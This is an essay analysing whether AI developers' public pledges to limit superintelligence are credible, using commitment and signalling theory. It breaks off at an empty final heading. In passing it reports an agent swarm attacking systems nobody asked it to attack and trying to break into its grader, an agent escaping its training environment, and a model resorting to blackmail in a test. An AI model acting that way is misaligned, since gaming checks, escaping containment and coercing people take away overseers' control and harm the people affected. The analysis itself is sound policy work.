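# Can AI developers credibly commit to limits on superintelligence through public statements?

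## What have AI developers promised about superintelligence?

Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models say they are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They also publish statements about what they will do on the way there and what they will refuse to do. Two such statements appeared on 30 November 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote one, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the other. No law required either company to publish anything. Whether such statements can bind the companies depends first on what the companies have said, which is often less than the headlines suggested.

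A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the clearest cases, and Meta, xAI and Microsoft are close enough behind for their promises to matter. Their public statements vary widely in how firmly they bind the company. A vision statement describes the future a developer is working towards and the principles it is following. A voluntary commitment is a promise about future conduct that no law required the developer to make. A red line is a limit on actions or capabilities that a developer says it will not cross, or will cross only after meeting conditions named in advance. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which safeguards a developer must have in place when its models reach certain measured levels of ability, called capability thresholds.

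One document can mix all of these, and readers easily mistake one for another. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed among the company's goals to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) That is a vision, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that OpenAI had broken it. Outsiders could more easily hold a company to a promise to stop training at a given test score. Companies can also change their visions with little formality. In October 2025 OpenAI was aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026 it expected that AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers" might do a significant fraction of its research by that date.

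### Earlier promises

The oldest promise that still matters is in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, in which the company promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect their unreleased models from theft (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

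The White House list covers testing, security, the labelling of AI-made content and research on social harms, but it does not limit how capable a model may become. The safety frameworks came closer to setting such a limit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, says that the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels, listed the safeguards required at each, and committed the company to pause development if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

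OpenAI's leaders have changed their position on superintelligence considerably. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the benefits were too large, the cost of building it was falling every year, more and more groups were trying, and a ban would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. They also suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year, backed by an international inspectorate, so the idea of a shared limit predates the 2026 texts. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in late 2025, OpenAI wrote that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to robustly align them (make them pursue what people intend) and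 control them.

A developer could build such a system and use it in-house for research without "deploying" it in the ordinary sense of the word. "No one should" expresses a view about how everyone, OpenAI included, ought to act, but it doesn't specify what OpenAI will do when it is unsure whether it has the necessary control.

### Six questions to put to a promise

Readers can judge wording like this more easily if they ask the same questions of each promise: whom it binds, what triggers it, what the developer must then do, who checks, what follows a breach, and how the developer can change it later.

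The OpenAI Charter clause is a good test case because OpenAI drafted it more carefully than most. It binds only OpenAI, whatever other developers do. It applies if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The duty is also clear. OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

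OpenAI named nobody to judge whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it has come to building AGI, so the judgement falls to OpenAI, which has the most to lose if the clause applies. It also set no consequence for a breach and described no procedure for amending the clause. OpenAI seems to have pictured one project well ahead of the others, and may not have foreseen a closer race. Amodei now describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart. When several firms are that close and each believes it is the careful one, it is unclear whether any of them ever "comes close" first in the sense the clause needs.

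AGI is also a lower threshold than superintelligence. The Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The clause therefore concerns the race to AGI, and OpenAI could honour it fully even if the project it was assisting went on to build superintelligence.

### Limits that developers ask of everyone

Most of the companies' 2026 statements about slowing down are requests to the whole industry. In their June post, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts, which would make possible "slowing frontier development when needed" so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had called for the option of a pause a few days earlier. Altman and Pachocki's proposal would take effect only once governments had set up a body to decide when slowing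 down is needed.

The same post lists "Build an automated AI researcher" among OpenAI's goals, next to the prediction that AI doing AI research will soon determine the pace of progress. The Decoder finds the combination awkward. It is not quite a contradiction, because a company can reasonably want to move fast while supporting a limit that applies to everyone. But the June proposal holds OpenAI back only if somebody else creates that limit.

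Three months later, Amodei (2026) made a fuller case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can catch up. He said this slowdown, known as pacing, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two developments had changed his mind. First, since about the summer, AI systems had been speeding up the development of their own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more skilled swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

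He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because people could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of 2023. He now thinks an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He asks frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and their governments to then seek terms with authoritarian states. He gives no figure for the rate. He also concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, so Anthropic could not promise to deliver this part of the plan.

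Altman made similar requests that month, telling the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and calling for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

OpenAI published its most developed statement on limiting superintelligence, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and, in the same passage, argue for limits on superintelligence. Their two principles, as quoted in a commentary of the same title (Downes, 2026), are that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that progress past each successive capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

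The reasoning behind the first principle goes beyond the usual worry about AI with the wrong goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the concern that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", so even perfectly aligned AI could be a problem. On this view, the gap between people and machines must itself be limited. The limits are called "evolving" because the permitted gap can widen if people become more capable or if methods for securing and aligning AI improve. The limits also have to be common ones, the argument continues, because a cautious developer acting alone would fall behind.

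Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. They suggest using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure, and say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

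Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, dismissed the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is right that the post forbids nothing today, because nobody has set a limit yet. But he goes too far in dismissing the idea, since a limit that moves still rules something out at any given moment. There is also a decent argument against fixing the number now, because the methods for judging control are immature, rival companies have not agreed to anything, and a figure that OpenAI chose by itself might serve its own interests. The proposal's backers will be able to make the same argument next year, though, and without a deadline for naming the first threshold, they can leave it as a proposal for as long as they like.

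### What developers undertake alone

Anthropic's commitments are smaller than these schemes and much more specific. The September essay contains only one, which is that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work whether or not others followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that the evaluators have since begun work, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps to the rest of the industry.

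Part 2 also describes steps Anthropic has taken or is about to take without waiting for a law. The largest is a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the delay is meant to help secure the model's weights (the stored numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had forced the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay runs from November to January and that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with progress on safety by then.

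Amodei calls a six-week pause very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. ABC News also reports an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that Anthropic had invited to inspect its internal data, that Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was about double that of a year before. If so, a six-week pause gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have in late 2025. This supports Amodei's description, but pretraining is only one part of development, and the company can keep working on its existing models in the meantime.

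Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period between finishing training on any model that "advances the frontier" and using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei described this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The commitment is clear enough to test, apart from the question of who decides whether a model advances the frontier. Its practical effect is modest, because Anthropic can presumably keep using its previous model for the same research and so gives up only two weeks of the new model's advantage over the old one.

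The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause on release keeps a new model away from the public, including people who would misuse it, but the developer can still train the next one.

Much of this describes what Anthropic has already done, including postponing the training run. Its only promise is to postpone the run again if safety work falls short, and Anthropic itself will judge whether it has. Amodei describes the actions as first steps which "we hope to formalize over time", so for now the company can drop the waiting period or the release pause without breaking any rule it has set for changing them.

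OpenAI has fewer statements of this kind on record. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent got out of the sealed environment in which it was being trained, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost", as quoted by Constantin. This statement also describes a past action. In mid-September, Altman made a forward-looking statement that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, adding that pacing is not stopping, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*. This promise does bind OpenAI alone, but without a speed or a date, no one can say that the company has broken it.

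OpenAI has been unusually frank about how its promises may change. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), its April statement of operating principles, lists adaptability as one of them and commits the company to being "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". OpenAI can therefore alter any principle as long as it explains the change. Altman can imagine periods when the company would become more cautious, trading some of its users' freedom for more resilience against new risks. He also gives a past example of it becoming less cautious. OpenAI once hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and he now calls that "a misplaced worry". Both changes may be sensible, but a reader who wants to rely on an OpenAI red line should know that the company regards revising its positions as a virtue.

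In the same statement, Altman says he expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He is forecasting that OpenAI will need to hold back at some point, but he doesn't commit to doing so.

Microsoft took a different approach, publishing a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 that places duties on the models. The draft, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The draft implies a promise by Microsoft to train models that behave this way, but the company was not yet using it in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also does not cover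 what Microsoft would do if it found that it could no longer train a very capable model to behave this way. A limit on superintelligence would have to settle that question.

### Conditions for stopping altogether

Two sentences published on 30 November come closest to a red line on superintelligence. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future to get it, and added that "this is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make." Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he said, authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

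The OpenAI sentence is firmer in one respect than what the company wrote a year earlier, because it says "build" instead of "deploy" and so also covers systems that never leave the company. It is looser in another respect. The 2025 condition was the ability to align and control the system robustly, which one can at least imagine testing. The new condition is whether building the system "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", and people might disagree about whether that had happened even after the event. The sentence is described as a commitment, and it is one in the sense that it states which of two bad outcomes the company would choose. But in the hard cases, a developer will have a rival close behind and a system that is probably controllable, and its own staff will disagree about how probable that is.

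Amodei's condition has a similar weakness, because it depends on what Anthropic believes about AI in general. Nobody outside the company can observe that belief, and doubts about one particular model would not trigger the condition. Its notable strength is that it appears to override the argument about authoritarian states in the same sentence. Few companies have said, as Amodei appears to, that they would stop if safe AI turned out to be impossible, even though others might carry on.

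In the essay's introduction, Amodei takes the position that careful work can bring the risks down to an acceptable level. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who has followed these companies closely and thinks their precautions far too weak, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei "has to take this position", since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to pull the rest of the industry towards better practice. If so, the stop clause depends on Anthropic's leaders giving up the belief on which they founded the company. People sometimes abandon such beliefs, but they tend to need a lot of evidence first.

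Amodei would answer that the record supports him. He writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees, saying that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. The six-week delay at least shows that Anthropic will hold back a training run over a milder doubt than the one in the parenthesis. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would stop completely, since that would end its business.

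### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other frontier developers have published less about superintelligence, mostly in safety frameworks that deal with narrower dangers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024, ties safeguards to "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Later versions also cover models that might resist human control. Google presents some of the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested by early 2026 that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. Anthropic's six-week delay in November seems to conflict with that view, though six weeks may be too short to matter.

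In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a short letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, with a general assurance that the company would be rigorous about the risks. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 hardly addresses superintelligence. Under it, Meta would stop developing a model that it judged to pose a "critical" risk, but the company defines that risk by whether the model would uniquely enable certain cyber, chemical or biological attacks. A system could be far beyond human understanding and never meet that definition. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025 that does address loss of control, mainly through conditions for deployment such as a maximum rate of lying on a standard test. Such a maximum can be measured, unlike most of the statements above, but it does not restrict how capable a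 model can be.

### The answers side by side

The table applies the six questions to the main texts of 2026. It lists developers' promises about their own conduct first, then requests to the whole industry. A dash means that the wording discussed above does not settle the question.

| Statement | Whom it binds | Trigger | What the developer must do | Who checks | After a breach | How it can change |
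|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, September) | Anthropic | None needed; in force "now" | Give "ongoing, employee-like access" | The evaluators themselves | They "report incidents" | – |
| Training delay (Amodei, November) | Anthropic | In force; longer if safety work falls short by January | Postpone pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic | – | "hope to formalize over time" |
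| Waiting period (Amodei, November) | Anthropic | A new model "advances the frontier" | Wait 14 days before using it to improve later models | – | – | Experimental |
| Stop clause (Amodei, November) | Anthropic | It no longer believes that safe AI is possible | "we would stop" | Anthropic's own belief | – | – |
| Draft code of conduct (Microsoft, September) | Microsoft's models | A shutdown order, or a rule in the way of a task | Accept shutdown; fail the task | – | – | Revision to guide work from 2027 |
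| "Never build" sentence (OpenAI, November) | OpenAI; "every frontier lab" should join | Building it would surrender human control | "never build superintelligence" | None named | None named | – |
| International body (Altman and Pachocki, June) | All frontier developers | "when needed" | Slow "frontier development" | The proposed body | – | – |
| Coordination (Amodei, September) | Companies in democracies, then other states | – | Accept "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" | – | – | – |
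| Two principles (OpenAI, November) | All frontier developers | Each of the "successive capability thresholds" | Show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" | None named | None named | Limits are "evolving" |

The specific commitments in the table are mostly not the important ones. Where a developer has given a number, such as the six weeks or the 14 days, it could bear the sacrifice and soon recover. Where the commitment concerns superintelligence itself, either the developer decides whether the triggering condition has been met, or the duty depends on an agreement that does not yet exist. The evaluators are a partial exception, because their job includes verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which would seem to cover the delay and the waiting period. They can report that Anthropic has broken a commitment, but the company has not said what it would then owe anyone,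 and Amodei proposes setting those consequences through legislation.

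## When is a company's public promise believable?

A developer that promises to stop at some future point of danger may find, when that point comes, that stopping is against its interests. Its leaders may be sincere when they publish the promise but no longer want to keep it once a rival is close behind and a lot of money is at stake. A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect a developer to keep even when breaking it would benefit the developer. Economists and international relations scholars have long studied how to make such commitments, usually in the context of bargaining, inflation or war, and much of their work also applies to AI companies.

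### Promises that stop paying

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his victim. Both men would gain if the victim could bind himself not to inform on the kidnapper. But nothing would hold the victim to his promise once he was free, and both men know this, so the kidnapper keeps him captive. Schelling suggests that, as a last resort, the victim could commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence.

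The law gives companies a better way to make their promises believable. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Without it, a company would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not enforce repayment. As Schelling puts it, "the right to be sued is the power to accept a commitment". A developer whose promises nobody can enforce lacks that power, which is a disadvantage only if it is careful and wants others to rely on its word.

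Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a promise can fail to be believable even when the one making it is neither dishonest nor short-sighted. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will build no levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people who foresee that will build anyway.

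Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that the government will go on choosing in the same way. They proved that a consistent policy can turn out worse than one fixed in advance. In their two-period model, people's first choice, x₁, depends on the policy they expect later, π₂. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as settled. Its calculation therefore leaves out the term

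(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁),

where S is how well society does and x₂ is what people do in the second period. The missing term is the good that a policy does beforehand, through people expecting it.

A red line on superintelligence has the same structure. Governments decide now whether to legislate, researchers decide whether to join, and rivals decide how hard to race, all based partly on what they expect the developer to do later. By the time the developer approaches the red line, they have already made those decisions. The developer has already benefited from the promise and has much less reason to keep it.

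Kydland and Prescott's answer is to follow a rule and give up the freedom to decide case by case. Schelling's advice on writing threats applies equally well to promises. He recommends leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because any loophole that others can see weakens the commitment, and tying the commitment to visible acts instead of intentions, even if the line has to be somewhat arbitrary. By this standard, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period does fairly well, and Amodei's stop clause does badly because it depends on a belief. A rigid rule may turn out to be wrong, and developers know much less about where the danger lies than a government knows about floods. That is a fair reason to leave some discretion in a promise, but it doesn't make the promise more believable.

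### When keeping a promise pays

Schelling observes that many agreements hold only because the parties value their future dealings more than the momentary gain from cheating. A simple condition makes this precise. Let g be what a developer gains by breaking its promise and q the chance that others notice. Let L be what it then loses in trust, staff and customers, and F the legal penalty. A developer that only weighs costs and benefits will keep the promise when

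q(L + F) ≥ g.

Suppose, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, that a developer would gain g = 5 by breaking its promise. There is a 50% chance that someone would notice, in which case the developer would lose trust worth 4, and there is no legal penalty. The expected loss is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is less than the gain, so the developer breaks its promise. The table keeps g at 5 and varies the other numbers.

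| Case (invented numbers, g = 5) | q | L | F | q(L + F) | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Every breach comes to light | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Trust is worth much more | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Just |
| A court can impose a penalty | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Just |
| Better detection and a small penalty | 0.9 | 4 | 2 | 5.4 | Yes |

Even certain detection would not deter the developer in this example, because the embarrassment would hurt it less than breaking the promise would benefit it. Penalties also do little without detection. If outsiders had only a one-in-ten chance of noticing a breach, L and F together would have to reach 50 to protect a promise that the developer would gain 5 by breaking. Moderate improvements to both detection and penalties achieve more here than a large improvement to detection alone.

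The condition treats a company as a single calculating decision-maker, but some executives would be ashamed to break a promise, and some engineers would refuse to help break it. Shame and refusal both lower g, and they may matter a good deal in practice. But outsiders can't easily measure them, and they can disappear when those people leave.

### Why superintelligence strains the condition

The closest thorough treatment of this problem concerns states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify a "power shift problem": a penalty large enough to matter today may look trivial to an actor that such AI has made far stronger or richer. An aggressive state could therefore show restraint for years, then break its word once it had the advantage.

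For a company close to superintelligence, g might include control of the most valuable technology ever made, plus whatever the company would have lost if a rival had built it first. Suppose that g in the example rises from 5 to 500. Even if everyone is certain to notice a breach, L and F must add up to 500, and no court can take more money from a company than it has. Schelling similarly points out that a contractor with no assets cannot make a believable promise to pay damages. Unlike states, however, companies operate under governments that can do more than fine them. A government that can physically halt a training run can remove the gain, so it doesn't need a penalty big enough to outweigh it. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for measures of this general kind, which make the forbidden act very difficult or impossible.

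Reputation weakens for a different reason. L is the value of being trusted in the future, so it depends on how much future there is. Suppose that being trusted is worth 1 a year, and that each year there is an 80% chance that the business will carry on in recognisable form. The expected value of future trust is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which adds up to 4, the figure in the worked example. If the yearly chance falls to 50%, the total falls to 1. A developer might expect superintelligence to end ordinary competition, either because one company, itself or a rival, will win so completely that it no longer needs anyone's trust, or because the technology will go badly wrong. If it expects any of these outcomes, it has little reason to protect its reputation. Patell and Guest note the same weakness among states, which normally hold one another to account through repeated dealings.

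They add a "type shift problem", in which the people who made a promise may change their minds or be replaced, and gaining great power may change what they want. This seems at least as serious for companies as for states. A new chief executive or controlling shareholder could take over the models without sharing the convictions behind the promise.

Developers can fairly reply that if a red line really marks the point where people lose control, crossing it would be a disaster for the company too. Then g would be negative, and the company would have reason to keep its promise without any outside penalty. But g depends on how likely the developer thinks disaster is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a controllable superintelligence is worth 100 to the developer and an uncontrollable one is worth −1,000. A developer that puts the chance of losing control at 20% expects to lose 120 by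 going ahead (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000). One that puts it at 5% expects to gain 45. The developer has its own reason to keep the promise only if it puts the chance above about 9%. Outsiders want the promise mainly as protection against a developer that is too optimistic, so the reply leaves the harder half of the problem unsolved.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Outsiders also cannot tell from a public statement how much a developer would sacrifice for safety. A company that would sacrifice a great deal can publish the same essay as one that would sacrifice nothing. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that the company gives up nothing by making it or breaking it.

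Cheap talk can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) developed the standard model, in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver must act on what the sender chooses to reveal. The sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, as a developer would if it knew the exact risk but said only that it was "moderate". The closer the two parties' interests are, the more informative the talk. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) describes the other extreme, where messages carry no information because the sender wants the receiver to do the same thing whatever the truth is. A developer that wants the public to trust it, whether or not it deserves trust, is in that position. Its own safety researchers may learn more from the same statement, since they share more of its aims, and so might a rival that also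 wants to slow down.

A costly signal solves this problem because a less careful developer would lose too much by copying it. Michael Spence introduced the idea in a 1973 paper on job markets. A degree can show an employer that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able workers find degrees easier to get. For a signal to work among AI developers, careless developers must lose more by sending it than they would gain from being believed, and careful developers must lose no more than they would gain.

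How much more a sacrifice costs a careless developer than a careful one matters more than the amount of money involved. Kartik, in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, distinguishes Spence's kind of signal from "burning money", which costs every sender the same. Suppose being thought careful is worth 3 to either kind of developer (another invented number). A sacrifice that costs each of them 2 is worth making for both, and one that costs each of them 4 is worth making for neither, so an observer can't tell them apart in either case. If the sacrifice costs the careful developer 1 and the careless one 6, only the careful one gains by making it, and an observer can tell which is which.

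Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) studies how states show that they mean what they say, and distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs, which they bear up front whatever happens later, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they back down, as when they make a public vow that voters will remember. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either kind of signal, which Fearon finds puzzling because real leaders sometimes do.

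A company's public red line is an attempt to tie its hands. It raises L in the keeping condition by giving critics a sentence to quote later, but it may not raise L enough. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two types to Fearon's pair: instalment costs, which the sender will bear in the future regardless, and reducible costs, which the sender bears now but can recover by keeping its word. In controlled experiments on all four, a high cost made every type of signal more believable, but at a low cost only reducible costs did better than a signal that cost nothing. If people judge companies as Quek's subjects judged his signals, a vow that exposes a company to only mild embarrassment is worth about as much as no vow. Quek measured whether people believed the signals, and people may believe a signal they shouldn't.

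### Essays, data, delays and inspectors

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on how AI companies show good intentions, proposes asking how hard a signal would be to send without doing what it is supposed to show. The table applies that question, along with the two costs in the separating condition, to four things a developer might do.

| Signal | Cost to a careful developer | Extra cost to a careless one | How to fake it |
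|---|---|---|---|
| An essay | A few days' work | Criticism if others later catch it out | Write one |
| Commercially sensitive data on training | Useful hints for rivals | The figures may reveal a breach | Publish only flattering figures |
| A delayed release | Lost sales | Often none | Delay a model that was not ready, or keep using it in-house |
| Inspectors with free access | Staff time, some risk of leaks | They may find what it is hiding | Limit what they can see or report |

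An essay does not make a company's promise believable. Sensitive data, such as a record of how quickly a model improved during training, makes it more believable, provided someone can check that the figures are complete.

Delay is harder to judge, because it can be very expensive for careful and careless companies alike. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argued in June that a new model earns good margins for only a few months before competitors catch up, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which a company can recover its costs. A delay distinguishes a careful company from a careless one only if the careful company gets something from the time that the other doesn't value, such as the chance to fix a fault. What a company did during a delay is therefore better evidence than how long the delay lasted.

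Inspection comes closest to meeting the condition, because the harm it could do a developer depends directly on what there is to find. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are one such signal. The main obstacle, according to former OpenAI policy researcher Brundage in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, is that sharing the evidence outsiders would need may compromise security, privacy or trade secrets. He wrote before the 2024 American election that the White House commitments had not achieved credibility, and that no pre-release testing had come near the standard he had in mind. He suggested neutral auditors who could vouch for a claim without publishing the evidence behind it, but conceded that a decisive signal might require a developer to give up more flexibility than it could accept.

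### A signalling report and a boardroom fight

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper gives AI examples of each of Quek's four types. Public commitments to test models tie hands, and investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost. Continuing checks on how data centres use their chips impose instalment costs. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost, since the sender may earn it back.

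One case study by Imbrie and his co-authors compared OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and how the company had tried to reduce them. They thought the card worked poorly as a signal of commitment to safety, because the earlier release of ChatGPT had signalled the opposite more strongly. They were more impressed that Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. They classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost and thought the delay showed a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

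The delay cost Anthropic something, perhaps a great deal, given what ChatGPT's early lead turned out to be worth. But Anthropic stopped waiting once a rival had released first, so the delay showed a reluctance to go first without testing whether Anthropic would stay behind. That limits its value as a guide to how the company would act near superintelligence. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may see costs differently from governments. An official might read a delay as a sacrifice when the company regards it as sensible product planning.

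Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out, and its reception is some evidence about L. By her account in Fortune (2024), the comparison enraged Altman, who then lied to other directors to push her out. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. In both accounts, Altman cared quite a lot about an unfavourable comparison in a think-tank report, so a reputation for safety was worth something to him.

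The board dismissed Altman that November and later said it could not believe what he told it. He was back within five days, under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff. The dispute was about candour, not a broken safety promise, so the comparison is imperfect. But the condition for keeping a promise depends on staff and business partners punishing a breach, and here they used their influence to bring back the person the board had tried to remove.

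### The race to the top

Amodei believes that L can grow over time and that one company can make it grow for the others, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, X. When they accept, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in X, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

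The argument is plausible, especially for hiring, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. The spread of safety frameworks from Anthropic to its rivals is also consistent with it. But governments were pressing for such policies at the same time, and the main evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's recollection. A proper test would be to find a practice Anthropic adopted that no government had asked for, and check whether the rivals that lost the most recruits to Anthropic copied it first.

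There is some evidence on the other side. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had resorted to blackmail in a test. Fortune (2025) raised the possibility that such openness might lead rivals to disclose less, to avoid similar headlines. It noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model, and that OpenAI and Google had both published such documents late. Both companies were falling short of a practice they had already adopted, while Anthropic was competing hard for their staff.

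Even where the Race to the Top works, it favours practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily adopt. A company can copy a published policy without copying its strictness, and a job candidate will struggle to tell the difference. A limit on superintelligence would be much harder to spread this way, because many researchers want to work on the most capable models, and a company that gave up its lead might lose as many recruits as it gained. Amodei acknowledges a version of this, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the company in front, while being in front also speeds up the field. The Race to the Top therefore gives a safety-minded company a reason to stay ahead, even though a binding limit might one day require it to give up its lead.

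### Pledges as marketing

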